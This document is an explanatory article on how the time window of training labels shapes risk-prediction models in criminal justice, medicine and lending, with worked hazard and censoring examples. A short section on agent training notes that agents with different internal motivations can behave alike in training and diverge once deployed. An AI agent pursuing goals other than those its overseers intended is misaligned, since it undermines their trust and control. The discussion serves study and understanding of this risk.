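# How the time horizon of training labels shapes what a model learns to pursue

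## Labels, outcome proxies and follow-up windows

A prediction model learns from past cases with recorded outcomes, called labels. Training adjusts the model until its outputs fit the labels as closely as possible. Courts, hospitals and lenders use such models to estimate the risk of an arrest, an illness or a missed payment. Every label covers a limited period, and the model's developers choose how long it is. Developers face a similar choice when they train AI agents, which are programs that take actions, by rewarding some results and not others.

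Suppose police arrest a man fourteen months after he leaves prison. His label is 0 (no new arrest) in a dataset that tracks people for 12 months after release, and 1 in a dataset that tracks them for 24 months. The same conduct therefore pushes a model trained on the first dataset to predict a lower risk of arrest for people of his age and record, and a model trained on the second to predict a higher one.

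Let T be the number of months from release to the first new arrest, and let w be the length of the tracking period in months. The label is Y_w = 1 if T ≤ w, and 0 otherwise. Here T = 14, so Y_12 = 0 and Y_24 = 1. The trained model estimates P(Y_w = 1 | x), the probability that the label is 1 given the facts x known at release. That estimate depends on w even when the report given to a judge shows only "high risk".

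### What the label stands for

Neither label records whether the man will commit another crime, which is what a parole board wants to know. That is the target outcome, the one the model's users care about, and often no record of it exists. The Appeal's *Risk Assessment*, an explainer on the tools that US courts use, points out that many crimes lead to no arrest and that police also arrest people who have committed no crime. Developers therefore train on an outcome proxy, a recorded event or quantity that stands in for the target. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives typical pairs: rearrest for recidivism (a return to crime), loan default for creditworthiness, and the cost of care for medical need. John Jay REC's *Recidivism* (2026), from a research centre at a New York college of criminal justice, asks whether the justice system's own data can measure its results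 at all.

Label bias, a systematic difference between a proxy and its target that often varies between groups, is a more serious problem than random error. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) prove in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* that when the proxy differs from the target only by independent noise, extra information about each person still generally improves predictions of the target. To show how label bias changes this, they compare two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. It takes fewer offences to build up the same arrest record there, so that person has probably offended less and, if the neighbourhood itself has little effect on conduct, will probably offend less in future. But the heavy policing makes another arrest more likely, so including the neighbourhood in a model will improve its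 predictions of arrests while making its predictions of crime worse.

How often this happens is hard to establish because the data don't include the target. When Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used real records of 25,918 felony cases from one US county, they had to simulate the offending, and the case for including location depended on how they assumed neighbourhood and crime were related.

Medical records have a similar weakness, because a diabetes label based on doctors' diagnoses depends on how often people see a doctor. According to *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023), risk scores built on such a label were too low for every group, especially Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. A better label was available in that case because everyone in the data had taken a blood test.

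Even a well-chosen event can leave a gap between the label and the target. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) distinguishes a proxy that is a different kind of thing from its target, such as cost in place of illness, from a label that measures the right kind of thing under the wrong conditions. For instance, the observed severity of a patient's illness may differ from the severity it would have reached without some confounding influence. The follow-up window, the period after the prediction date in which an event counts, can create this second kind of gap. A dataset may record arrests within 12 months without error when its users need to predict arrests within 24 months.

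### The choices inside a label

Kanter, Schreck and Veeramachaneni (2018) report in *Machine learning 2.0 Engineering data driven AI products* that, in their work with companies, labels typically reach data scientists as a list of true and false values with no note of their origin. Producing that list takes several decisions.

One choice in defining a label is which event to count. Kanter and colleagues describe an online course developer who wants to predict which students will drop out. Dropping out could mean no longer visiting the website, watching the videos or handing in assignments, and each definition produces a different set of dropouts. The Bureau of Justice Statistics (2026), in *Updated Recidivism Patterns Explorer tool now available*, offers a choice of new arrest, new conviction or return to prison as the measure of recidivism among released prisoners.

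A follow-up window also needs a start date. The National Institute of Justice's *Measuring Recidivism* (2008) defines recidivism by a starting event, a stopping event and the time between them. The starting event may be release from prison, entry into a programme or the first day of probation. The Nevada Sentencing Commission's *Framework for Defining and Measuring Recidivism* (2022) requires a clear starting point that is the same for everyone in the group. This matters because someone who spends ten months of a 12-month window in custody, as can happen when the window starts at sentencing, has only two months at liberty in which to reoffend.

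Some labels count only outcomes that occur after a gap following the prediction date. Avati, Jung and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Palliative Care with Deep Learning*, wanted to find hospital patients who would benefit from palliative care, which aims at comfort and at patients' own wishes near the end of life. Because benefit is hard to define, they trained their model to predict death between 3 and 12 months after the prediction date. Both limits reflect a judgement about who should get help. A death sooner than three months leaves too little time to arrange the care. Beyond twelve months, they reasoned, prediction becomes difficult, and a scarce service should go first to people with more immediate needs.

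Of the 131,009 patients with a recorded date of death, 15,713 had a prediction date that met all these conditions, including a year of earlier history. No training example shows a patient two months from death, although a hospital will certainly admit some. Avati and colleagues also chose the prediction date according to the outcome, taking the earliest suitable date for patients who died and the latest for those who did not. Clinicians can't apply that rule to a current patient because they don't yet know the outcome.

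The length of the follow-up window is the least debated choice. The typical period for measuring recidivism in the United States is three years after release, according to the National Academies. The developers of COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that many US courts use, chose rearrest within two years. The Appeal objects that a two-year label is of little use for bail decisions, because the judge needs to know about the short period before trial. This objection would apply even if arrests recorded crime perfectly.

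Finally, somebody has to decide what to do with people who drop out of sight before the window closes, a problem that statisticians call censoring. If our released man moves abroad after ten months, his 12-month label is unknown. Reps, Rijnbeek and colleagues (2021), in *An empirical analysis of dealing with patients who are lost to follow-up*, studied patients in treatment for depression. In their sample of 86,360, some 60% lacked a complete three-year record. They compared four approaches across 21 medical outcomes:

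- drop everyone who left early;
- keep everyone, and count a person as event-free if no event appears before they left;
- drop the early leavers who had no event, but keep those who had one;
- fit a survival model, which uses however much time each person was under observation.

The four approaches gave similar results with a one-year window but showed different biases with a three-year window. Reps and colleagues advise against the third approach in particular. It keeps patients who had the outcome and then died but discards patients who died without having it, so the people with the outcome look sicker than they should.

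### Measuring a model against its label

The table below shows 100 imaginary people released from prison, grouped by the probability of rearrest within 24 months that a model gave them.

| Model's score | People | New arrest within 24 months | No new arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| 40% | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| 65% | 20 | 13 | 7 |
| All | 100 | 30 | 70 |

The base rate is the share of cases in which the event occurs within the window, here 30%. It depends on how the label is defined as well as on the people. Of the 401,288 state prisoners released in the United States in 2005, 68% had a new arrest within three years and 83% within nine, according to the National Institute of Justice.

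A model is calibrated when its probabilities match how often the predicted event happens. Of the 30 people with a score of 40%, 12, or 40%, had a new arrest, and the other rows also match, so this model is perfectly calibrated for a 24-month label. If some of those arrests came in the second year, a judge who read the scores as 12-month probabilities would overestimate the risk.

The next two measures need a decision threshold, a score above which an institution acts. Suppose a parole office assigns close supervision to anyone who scores above 50%, which here is the 20 people in the 65% row. The positive predictive value is the share of those people who have a new arrest, 13 of 20, or 65%. The false positive rate is the share of people with no new arrest who are closely supervised anyway, 7 of 70, or 10%. Whether a positive is false depends on the label, so a man with a high score whose first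 new arrest comes in month fourteen is a false positive under a 12-month label but a correct prediction under a 24-month one.

AUC, short for area under the curve, measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person who had the event has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with a tie counting as half. The table yields 30 × 70 = 2,100 such pairs. The person with the new arrest scores higher in 1,359 pairs and ties in 532, so the AUC is (1,359 + 266) / 2,100, or about 0.77. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

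AUC depends only on the order of the predicted probabilities, so it does not detect errors in their size. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with a model for ovarian cancer in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. Dividing all the model's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUC unchanged, but women at extremely high risk would then be advised against the more extensive operation. A high AUC also does not show that the label was a good choice. The palliative care model's AUC of 0.93 means that it ranked patients very well by whether they would die within its window, but it does not measure how well the model ranked them by their need for palliative care.

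### Predicting and pursuing

Training on these labels does not give a predictor a goal. The model learns to estimate its label, and it is never rewarded during training for the effects of acting on the world. An institution then attaches a decision rule to the score, which together favour some people over others. Stanford's palliative care team, for example, was to receive the names of patients with high scores. A patient who will live three more years in severe pain may need that team badly, but an accurate model will give her a low score. The system seems to prefer patients who are close to death because of the label's 12-month limit and the way people decided to use the scores.

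The choice of decision rule also involves value judgements. For the ovarian cancer model, Van Calster and colleagues discuss a threshold of 10%, at which doctors accept up to nine extensive operations on benign tumours for every one on a malignant tumour. Two hospitals using the same model and label could treat the same woman differently if they chose different thresholds.

Agents are different because their outputs are actions, and their training depends on the results of those actions. A reward is a number that the training process assigns to what the agent does, and an episode is the stretch of interaction over which training adds up those rewards. Training selects for behaviour that raises reward, in the sense that it makes such behaviour more common. For example, if a chat agent's reward is the user's rating at the end of a conversation, training strengthens whatever internal computation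 led to high ratings.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward shapes an agent's habits of thought and does not automatically become the thing it values. In this view, rewarding a robot for picking up trash strengthens the routines it uses to recognise trash, move towards it and put it away. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* discusses the idea that training favours whatever motivations produce well-rewarded behaviour. The post adds that agents with quite different motivations can behave almost identically in training and then very differently once people put them to use.

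"Pursue" can therefore mean two things for an agent. In the weaker sense, the agent reliably does what training reinforced, which follows from how training works. In the stronger sense, the agent has a goal and chooses actions to reach it. This is a hypothesis about what the agent learned internally, and good behaviour during training is compatible with many such goals.

The training horizon is how far ahead a consequence can lie and still affect a predictor's label or an agent's reward. The 12-month prison model has a horizon of twelve months from release, so an arrest in month fourteen has no effect on what the model learns. An agent's horizon usually extends no further than the end of the episode, and discounting, which gives delayed rewards less weight, can make it shorter in practice.

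## How the length of the window changes labels and rankings

Lengthening the follow-up window changes some labels from 0 to 1, as it did for the man arrested in month fourteen, but never from 1 to 0, so no one's probability of a positive label can fall. The ranking of people by that probability can stay the same or reverse, depending on when each person is most at risk.

### From the hazard to the label

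T is still the time in months from release to the first new arrest, and Y_H is the label for a window of H months. The survival function S(t | x) is the probability that a person with the facts x still has no new arrest at time t. Everyone either has an arrest by month H or does not, so

P(Y_H = 1 | x) = P(T ≤ H | x) = 1 − S(H | x).

The survival function comes from the hazard h(t | x), the rate at which first arrests occur at time t among people who have had none so far. In a short interval dt, a fraction h(t | x) dt of those people have their first arrest, and S falls by that fraction of its current value. Adding up these falls over the whole window gives S(H | x) = exp(−Λ(H | x)), where Λ(H | x) is the cumulative hazard, the integral of h(t | x) from 0 to H. Therefore

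P(Y_H = 1 | x) = 1 − exp(−Λ(H | x)).

With a constant hazard of 0.02 a month, the cumulative hazard over 12 months is 0.24 and the probability of an arrest is 1 − exp(−0.24), or 21%. The probability is lower than the cumulative hazard because each month fewer people remain who have not yet been arrested.

### When a longer window leaves the order alone

Hazards are proportional when each person's hazard is a fixed multiple of a shared baseline: h(t | x) = r(x) h₀(t). The baseline can take any shape. It might be high in the first weeks after release and low later, provided that it rises and falls for everyone together. The cumulative hazard is then r(x) Λ₀(H), and

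P(Y_H = 1 | x) = 1 − exp(−r(x) Λ₀(H)).

For every H, a person with a larger r(x) has a larger probability. Chen (2024), in *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes*, makes the same point with survival curves. Under proportional hazards, every person's curve is a power of one baseline curve, so two people's curves cannot cross.

Suppose person B has a hazard of 0.02 a month and person C has a hazard of 0.01. Their risks are 11% and 6% at 6 months, 21% and 11% at 12 months, and 38% and 21% at 24 months. An agency with one place on a supervision programme would give it to B under any of these labels. An agency that supervises everyone above 20% would supervise neither under the 6-month label, only B under the 12-month label, and both under the 24-month label. If it lengthens the window but keeps the same threshold, it will classify more people as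 high risk even though nobody's conduct has changed.

A model's AUC can also change with the length of the window, even if the model ranks people in the same order, because the window determines who counts as having had the event.

### When the order reverses

We can compare B with A, whose hazard is 0.04 a month for the first six months and 0.005 a month after that. A might be someone who leaves prison with no home or job and is at fairly low risk once settled.

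| Window | Cumulative hazard, A | Cumulative hazard, B | Risk, A | Risk, B | Who gets the one place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.24 | 0.12 | 21% | 11% | A |
| 12 months | 0.27 | 0.24 | 24% | 21% | A |
| 14 months | 0.28 | 0.28 | 24% | 24% | tie |
| 24 months | 0.33 | 0.48 | 28% | 38% | B |

After month six, A's cumulative hazard is 0.24 + 0.005(H − 6) and B's is 0.02H. The two are equal at H = 14, where the order flips. A's hazard drops below B's at month six, but for the next eight months A still has the higher total risk since release, and the label depends on that total.

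The window also changes what a model learns about the facts that distinguish A from B. Suppose a logistic regression, a standard model for yes/no labels, has one input that is 1 for people like A and 0 for people like B. With plenty of data, the input's coefficient would be about +0.75 under a 6-month label, +0.13 under a 12-month label and −0.45 under a 24-month label. Being like A would therefore raise the predicted risk under the two shorter windows and lower it under the longest, and each model would be correct about its own label.

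The better label depends on when the programme can help. A programme might have 100 places for 200 candidates, 100 like A and 100 like B. Without support, the A group would have 21 arrests over six months and the B group 11, so if support lasts six months, the places should go to the A group. Over two years, the A group would have 28 arrests and the B group 38, so if support lasts that long, a 12-month label would send the places to the wrong group.

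*Personalized Survival Predictions for Cardiac Transplantation via Trees of Predictors* (2017) reports that the patient features that matter most for survival three months after a heart transplant differ from those that matter most at longer horizons. Its method therefore makes separate predictions for 3 months, 1 year, 3 years and 10 years, and allows two patients' survival curves to cross.

Comparisons between groups can depend on the window even where no curves cross. Han, Greenewald and Shah (2025), in *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms*, compared how long Black and white defendants in the same COMPAS risk category went without a new arrest. In the low-risk category, they found no significant difference over roughly the first seven months. With longer follow-up the difference was significant, with the share of defendants who had no new arrest falling faster among Black defendants. A study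 with a six-month label would have missed this gap. The gap may have begun earlier than seven months, because a small, steady difference becomes easier to detect as arrests accumulate. In the medium- and high-risk categories, the curves stayed similar throughout.

Crossing hazards also make accuracy harder to measure. The concordance index, a common measure for models of event times, is the share of comparable pairs in which the person with the higher risk score has the event first. It suits models that give each person one score for all horizons. *A Proper Concordance Index for Time-Varying Risk* (Gandy and Matcham, 2022) shows by simulation that when relative risk changes over time, existing versions of the index can favour a wrong model over the one that generated the data. *Survival stacking* (2021) recommends measuring AUC at a stated, meaningful horizon for models whose ranking may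 change over time.

### Cases whose window has not finished

Censoring can happen even if nobody moves away, because the developer has to extract the data on a particular day. Suppose an agency released 1,000 people 30 months ago and another 1,000 people 12 months ago, all with B's hazard, and wants to train a model on 24-month labels. The true 24-month risk is 38%. In the older group, 381 people were arrested within 24 months and 619 were not. In the newer group, 213 people have been arrested so far and 787 have not.

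To get the right arrest rate, the agency has to leave out the whole newer group, including the 213 people already arrested, whose label will be 1 whatever happens next. Keeping those 213 and dropping only the 787 people whose labels are unknown gives a rate of 594 out of 1,213, or 49%. Recording the 787 as arrest-free gives 594 out of 2,000, or 30%. A case should enter the data only if its whole window has elapsed, whatever its outcome. The news organisation ProPublica broke this rule in its widely used COMPAS data, as Barenstein (2019) found in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*.

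Kim, Lai and Zhang (2026) prove in *Tabular Foundation Models Can Do Survival Analysis* that training only on cases whose censoring time (when observation stops) lies beyond the horizon recovers the true risks, given enough data. The proof assumes that, among people with the same facts x, the censoring time is independent of the event time. This assumption would fail here if, say, a new parole policy had made the recent group different from the older one.

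The rule is easy to apply when the extraction date is the only cause of censoring, because the developer can calculate how much time has passed for each person. It is harder when people move away, because nobody knows when someone arrested in month six would otherwise have moved. Kim and colleagues solve this by weighting people. Those who remain event-free and under observation up to the horizon H get a weight of 1, and those lost before it without an event get 0. Someone with an event at time T gets G(H)/G(T), where G(t) is the probability of still being under observation after time t.

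In the example, the data cover everyone until month 12 and half of them after that. Each of the 426 arrests in the first year therefore gets a weight of one half, and each of the 168 in the second year gets a weight of 1. The weighted total is 381 arrests among 1,000 people, or 38%, and this estimate also uses the agency's recent data.

In practice the correction may make little difference to rankings. Kim and colleagues tested many methods on 54 datasets, half of which were missing the event time for more than 57% of cases. With the algorithm XGBoost, their weighted method had an average concordance index of 0.688, against 0.690 for an earlier method that gives all observed labels equal weight. The weights slightly reduced the error in the predicted probabilities, from 0.160 to 0.156.

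Errors are larger when the people who drop out differ from those who stay. In a simulation by Reps and colleagues, about half of the training patients dropped out, and the sickest left first. A model trained by keeping the dropouts who had the outcome and discarding those who didn't had an AUC of 0.607 on patients with complete follow-up, compared with 0.677 for a model trained on everyone. The first model's AUC was 0.837 on its own training data, so a developer who checked it there would have thought it was the better model. When patients dropped out at random, discarding the same group made almost no difference to AUC.

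The window should also count as elapsed once enough calendar time has passed, even if the person's records end earlier. Reps and colleagues note that a heart attack often kills the patient, which ends their records. If a developer drops everyone with incomplete records, these fatal cases disappear from the training data and the model learns to predict heart attacks that people survive.

A drawback of the rule is that, under a 24-month label, the newest usable case is already two years old. Lenders have the same problem and call loans that are too recent to judge "immature."

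### Labels for the second year

A developer interested in later behaviour might train a model on arrests in months 13 to 24. If the label means a first arrest, it applies only to people who were not arrested in the first year. Their risk is 1 − S(24 | x)/S(12 | x), which is 6% for people like A and 21% for people like B. These figures would be misleading on the day of release, because they leave out everyone first arrested during the first year.

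The mix of people without a new arrest also changes over the first year, because those with higher hazards tend to be arrested sooner. Suppose 1,000 released people look identical in the records, but half have a constant hazard of 0.06 a month and half a constant hazard of 0.01. After 12 months, about 243 of the first half and 443 of the second have no new arrest. The average hazard among them is 0.028, down from 0.035 for the full group, although no individual's hazard has changed. A's falling hazard could have the same cause. The model's estimate for A depends only on the facts x, and the people who share those facts may include a few with a very high hazard, most of whom are arrested early.

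Dumas and Stensrud (2025) show in *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice* how this selection by survival can distort comparisons. They construct a breast cancer trial in which a treatment halves the yearly hazard of recurrence or death for half of the patients, from 0.05 to 0.025, and does nothing for the other half, whose hazard is 0.10. The ratio of the hazard in the treated group to that in the untreated group is 0.83 in the first year and 0.78 by the fifth. The treatment seems to get stronger even though its effect on each kind of patient is constant. This happens because the patients it cannot help leave both groups faster, so those it does help make up a growing share of the remaining treated group. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, since it balances the groups only at the start. *The built-in selection bias of hazard ratios formalized using structural causal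 models* explains that treatment and other risk factors become dependent among survivors even if they were unrelated at the start.

It can be hard to say why a predictor stops working in later periods. *Analysis of time-to-event for observational studies* (2020) fits separate models to two-year windows starting at 0, 1 and 2 years, each for the cancer patients still alive at that point. The effect of the cancer's stage at baseline stays roughly constant, but the baseline Karnofsky score, a rating of how well a patient copes with daily life, carries no important information in the two later windows. The score may have gone out of date, or the low-scoring patients who survived the first year may have been tougher than their scores suggested.

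Dumas and Stensrud recommend comparing risks over a whole period counted from the start, such as the risk of death within five years, so that the comparison isn't limited to people who survived the first part of the period. A label covering all 24 months has the same advantage over one covering only the second year.

### Competing events

Some people never have the event because something else happens first. A patient with an artificial hip may die before the implant needs replacing, and a man on parole may go back to prison for missing appointments before any new arrest. In an ordinary dataset both get the label 0, the same as someone who was free for the whole window and was never arrested.

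A competing event can reverse a ranking as the window lengthens, even when the hazards of the event being predicted are proportional. Suppose a man on parole has a monthly hazard of 0.02 for arrest and 0.03 for return to custody for breaking parole rules. His probability of being arrested within H months, without first returning to custody, is (0.02/0.05) × (1 − exp(−0.05H)). Another man, released without supervision, has a monthly arrest hazard of 0.015 and no competing hazard. At 6 months, their probabilities of a positive label are 10% and 9%. At 24 months, they are 28% and 30%. The second man ranks higher over the longer window, although his arrest hazard is lower in every month, because the first man may return to custody before any arrest.

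*A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* defines this quantity, the cumulative incidence, as the probability of having the event of interest by a given time with no competing event before it. It is the right figure for a police force predicting how many arrests to expect. A parole board deciding whether to keep someone under supervision may need to know what that person would do if nobody returned them to custody, which the cumulative incidence does not measure.

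One response is to treat the competing event as censoring, as Han and colleagues do with returns to custody for non-criminal violations. The resulting estimate applies to what *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* calls "an ideal world where the other types of events do not exist". For the man on parole, the estimate would be 38% at 24 months instead of 28%. This is too high as a forecast of real events. *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty data* makes the same criticism of estimates that treat dead patients as if their implants could still need replacing. The estimate is valid for the ideal world only if the two events are independent, which no test can establish, according to *Competing risks data in clinical oncology*. Independence seems doubtful in parole, since people who miss appointments may well be more likely to reoffend.

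### What time-to-event models fix

A time-to-event model trains on when the event happened, or when observation stopped, instead of on a yes/no label. Someone who moves abroad after ten months therefore still contributes ten months of evidence. In *Discrete-Time Survival Analysis for Heart Failure Mortality Prediction* (2026), the survival models keep all 299 patients, while a yes/no model of death within 180 days must exclude patients whose status at 180 days is unknown.

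When the developer turns the results into scores, every score must cover the same horizon, because unequal follow-up can still distort rankings. Suppose two students each have a 1% chance of dropping out in any week. The total risk is 10% for the one followed for 10 weeks and 26% for the one followed for 30. *An Auditable Policy-Simulation Framework for Student Dropout in Intervention-Free Data* (2026) warns that adding up risk over the weeks each student was observed can therefore reverse a ranking by average weekly risk.

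Users can choose that horizon after training. Lee and Lee (2025), in *A Behavioral Scorecard Model Using Survival Analysis*, estimated monthly default hazards (h) for US mortgages followed for up to 36 months. They multiplied the monthly values of 1 − h to get survival probabilities, then built a score for default within six months. A bank could use the same hazards for a one-year score. The choice of horizon has less effect in the basic form of the widely used Cox model, which assumes proportional hazards. It changes the probabilities but not the ranking, so this model could not show A and B changing places.

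Yes/no labels also discard the timing of events. A two-year label treats a death in month 3 the same as one in month 23. Yadav, Routman and Foong (2026), in *The Cost of Binarizing Survival Outcomes in Clinical Prognostic Modeling*, measured this loss in 2,994 patients who had radiation treatment for head and neck cancer. A selection procedure that used a yes/no label for survival beyond two years picked eight predictors. A version that used survival times picked nine, including smoking history and overall cancer stage, which the first had missed. The second version could also use patients whose two-year status was unknown, so to test whether they explained the difference, the researchers reran it on only the 2,635 patients whose status was known. It still picked eight of its nine predictors, including smoking history but not overall stage. The new set also predicted the two-year label itself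 better, raising the AUC from 0.797 to 0.826.

Other evidence is less favourable to using event times. Reps and colleagues compared a Cox model with logistic regression for two outcomes and windows of one to eight years. When both used all the patients, the Cox model ranked them no better. Yadav and colleagues also found that in a smaller group of surgical patients, some simple survival models ranked patients slightly better with the predictors chosen by the yes/no method. The gain from event times seems to depend on the data and on how the developer selects predictors.

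Modelling when an event happens cannot correct a poor choice of event. For example, if arrests are used to measure crime, heavy policing of a neighbourhood distorts when arrests happen as well as how many there are, so the labels remain biased.

The model also cannot provide evidence about a period that nobody observed. Chen notes that when the data stop at some point, estimating survival beyond it requires an assumption about the shape of the curve. Suppose a developer has only six months of data on A and B and assumes that each hazard continues unchanged. The 24-month forecast for B is 38%, which is correct. The forecast for A is 62%, but the true figure is 28%, so A wrongly stays at the top of the list.

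## Arrest, conviction and follow-up length in recidivism models

Crossing hazards can reverse how people rank by risk, but this does not show how often such reversals happen in practice. In recidivism studies that compare labels directly, changing the event, such as from arrest to conviction, has usually had a larger effect on which factors predict the label than changing the follow-up length. Some of the contrary evidence comes from comparisons that changed several things at once.

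### Many labels for the same young people

Florida's juvenile justice department keeps records detailed enough to support dozens of labels for the same person. Siennick, Casey and colleagues (2023) used these records in *A Two-State Examination of Varied Measurement Strategies for Juvenile Reoffending* to study 104,354 spells of supervision that ended between July 2012 and June 2017. The young people were leaving probation, a residential facility or a diversion programme for less serious cases.

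The juvenile system has its own names for the stages of a case. A referral is roughly an arrest, an adjudication is roughly a conviction, and a commitment places the young person in a residential facility.

| Event counted | Records searched | Window | Share of spells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral | Juvenile | 12 months | 22.4% |
| Adjudication | Juvenile | 12 months | 14.2% |
| Commitment | Juvenile | 12 months | 3.6% |
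| Referral or arrest | Juvenile and adult | 12 months | 33.4% |
| Adjudication or conviction | Juvenile and adult | 6 months | 13.2% |
| Adjudication or conviction | Juvenile and adult | 12 months | 20.7% |
| Adjudication or conviction | Juvenile and adult | 24 months | 28.8% |

The base rate ranges from under 4% to over 33% for the same young people. The choice of event also interacts with the length of the window. Courts take time, so if an agency dates a conviction by its verdict, a short window will miss offences committed within it.

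The choice of records can unintentionally shorten the follow-up window. If someone leaves supervision six months before reaching adulthood, a 12-month label built only from juvenile records can capture new offences for just six months. Such a label makes older teenagers look safer than they are, and in the Florida data age at release was a stronger predictor when the label left out adult records. Young people leaving diversion also had a higher recidivism rate than those leaving probation when Siennick and colleagues used only juvenile records, but a lower rate when they added adult records.

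Comparisons between states also depend on the length of the follow-up window. Among young people on probation, 10.5% in Florida and 6.6% in Oregon had a felony adjudication or conviction within 12 months, so Florida's rate was 59% higher. Within 24 months the rates were 16.1% and 13.6%, so Florida's was only 18% higher. Because Florida starts counting when supervision ends and Oregon starts when probation begins, these figures can't show which state's young people reoffend more.

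### Which predictors change

For a model, whether the same facts predict each label matters more than the change in base rates, which was inevitable. Siennick and colleagues fitted regressions for several labels together and tested whether each predictor's coefficient differed between labels. With 23 facts about the young person and three labels, each set of labels gave 69 comparisons.

When the event changed from referral to adjudication to commitment, 18 of the 69 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, across 11 of the 23 predictors. When the window changed from 6 to 12 to 24 months, 13 comparisons showed one, across six predictors. The gap was much larger for 11 characteristics of the young person's neighbourhood and county, such as unemployment and police numbers, where 16 of 33 comparisons differed by event and only 2 by window.

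Most of the significant differences were small, which is unsurprising in a sample large enough to detect very slight ones. One of the biggest was in the effect of sex, as being male multiplied the odds of a referral by about 1.6 and the odds of a commitment by about 2.5. As the follow-up window lengthened, prior misdemeanours, prior felonies and a history of running away became weaker predictors, while sex, age at release and age at first offence became stronger.

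A likely reason for the window's small effect is that the labels overlap so much. Of the spells with a positive 24-month label, 72% already had a positive label at 12 months and 46% at 6 months. A coefficient would change much only if its variable predicted second-year offences very differently from first-year ones. Changing the label from referral to commitment is different because officials decide which cases go further. Only about one spell in six with a referral also had a commitment. Judges consider the seriousness of the offence and the young person's record, so a model of commitment partly learns how judges decide.

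A longer follow-up window can make a predictor statistically significant by adding recidivists to the data, even when the predictor's coefficient barely changes. In the smaller Oregon sample, with 2,743 spells, having delinquent friends had a coefficient of 0.522 for felony recidivism within 12 months and 0.551 within 24 months. Only the 24-month coefficient was statistically significant, because the number of recidivists had risen from about 200 to about 470. A developer who keeps only significant predictors would therefore include delinquent friends only in the 24-month model.

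Agencies usually combine such facts into a single score. Siennick and Pupo (2022), in *Exploring Variation in the Strength of Association of a Validated Recidivism Risk Score*, tested one Florida score against seven measures of juvenile recidivism. It predicted all seven, and how strongly it did so differed significantly only when the type of event changed. For instance, it predicted referral better than adjudication or conviction. *Does Measurement Matter?* (2024), a study of 14,537 probation terms in Florida, likewise found that predictors kept the same direction and significance across follow-up lengths. Both studies used data on young people in the same state system over much the same years, so their results are not fully independent.

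### Stable rankings and a widening gap

Evidence from outside that system also suggests that rankings settle early. In *Time-Free Effects in Predicting Recidivism Using Both Fixed and Variable Follow-Up Periods*, Flores, Cohen and colleagues (2017) found that estimates of how well a risk tool predicted reoffending barely changed once follow-up passed seven months. Methods that used event times gave similar results to methods that used a fixed window.

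The same study found that risk fell the longer people went without offending, except among those the tool rated low risk. Hazards were therefore not proportional, but the ranking could still be the same at different follow-up lengths. Suppose a high-risk person has a monthly hazard of 0.06 for six months and 0.02 afterwards, and a low-risk person has a constant hazard of 0.01. Their risks of reoffending are 30% and 6% by six months, and 51% and 21% by 24 months. The ratio of their risks falls by about half, but the high-risk person always ranks higher.

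Han and colleagues found that outcomes for Black and white defendants with the same low COMPAS rating diverge after about seven months. Flores and colleagues also arrived at seven months, but this seems to be a coincidence, because the two studies measured different things. Flores and colleagues asked how well a tool separates people who reoffend from people who don't, while Han and colleagues asked whether people in the same risk category have the same outcomes whatever their race.

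A gap of the second kind can leave AUC unchanged. Suppose a tool gives the same low score to 500 Black and 500 white defendants, and 240 of them have a new arrest within two years. Those 240 might include 120 people from each group, or 140 Black and 100 white defendants. The tool's AUC is the same in both cases because it depends on how many people at each score had a new arrest, not on their race.

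The gap may also have opened some time before Han and colleagues could detect it. They used the log-rank test, which compares the number of arrests in each group with the number expected if the groups had the same hazard. If 1,000 white defendants had a monthly hazard of 0.010 and 1,000 Black defendants had a hazard of 0.013, the gap would exist from the first day, but the test would typically need about 220 arrests to detect it at the usual 5% level. That many arrests would take about ten months to accumulate, or around twice as long with half as many defendants. The seven-month figure may therefore reflect the size of the dataset more than anything in the defendants' lives.

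Han and colleagues suggest that unequal access to housing, jobs and support builds up over time, though they had no data on any of these. Heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods could also produce the gap, because the data record arrests. Either explanation would have to account for the lack of a significant gap in the medium- and high-risk categories.

A parole office that assigns places to the people with the highest scores would probably get similar results with a 12-month or a 24-month label. An office that treats the score as a probability, or assumes that the same score means the same risk in every group, has more reason to check which follow-up window the label used.

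### Prior arrests in the forecasting challenge

A 2021 National Institute of Justice contest seems to show a much larger effect of time. Teams received records of more than 25,000 people released from Georgia prisons to parole, and predicted who would be arrested for a new crime in the first, second and third years. *A Synthesis of the 2021 NIJ Forecasting Challenge Winning Reports* (White, Rief and colleagues, 2025) counts how many winning teams placed each variable among their five most important.

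| Variable | Year 1 (10 teams) | Year 2 (8 teams) | Year 3 (11 teams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior felony arrests | 70% | 0% | 18% |
| Gang affiliation | 80% | 38% | 55% |
| Age at release | 80% | 63% | 82% |
| Share of days employed | not available | 88% | 73% |
| Jobs per year | not available | 88% | 64% |
| Average days between drug tests | not available | 63% | 55% |

White, Rief and colleagues conclude that different variables predict recidivism at different times since release. This may be true, but the fall from 70% to 0% is poor evidence for it.

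The organisers withheld employment and drug-test data for the first-year forecasts, on the grounds that a parole officer would not have them at the time of release. When three strong new variables were added in the second round, others had to drop off the list of five, even if their relationship with arrest had not changed. New variables can also carry some of the same information as old ones. If people with many prior arrests find it harder to get work, a model with employment data will rely less on prior arrests.

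The people also changed between rounds. According to the rules in the National Institute of Justice's *Putting the results into context*, the organisers removed everyone arrested in year 1 from the test data before the second round, and everyone arrested in year 2 before the third. The number of men fell from 6,857 to 4,718 and then to 3,535. The rounds therefore used three successive windows, and the selection by survival described earlier could make long records less informative in the later ones.

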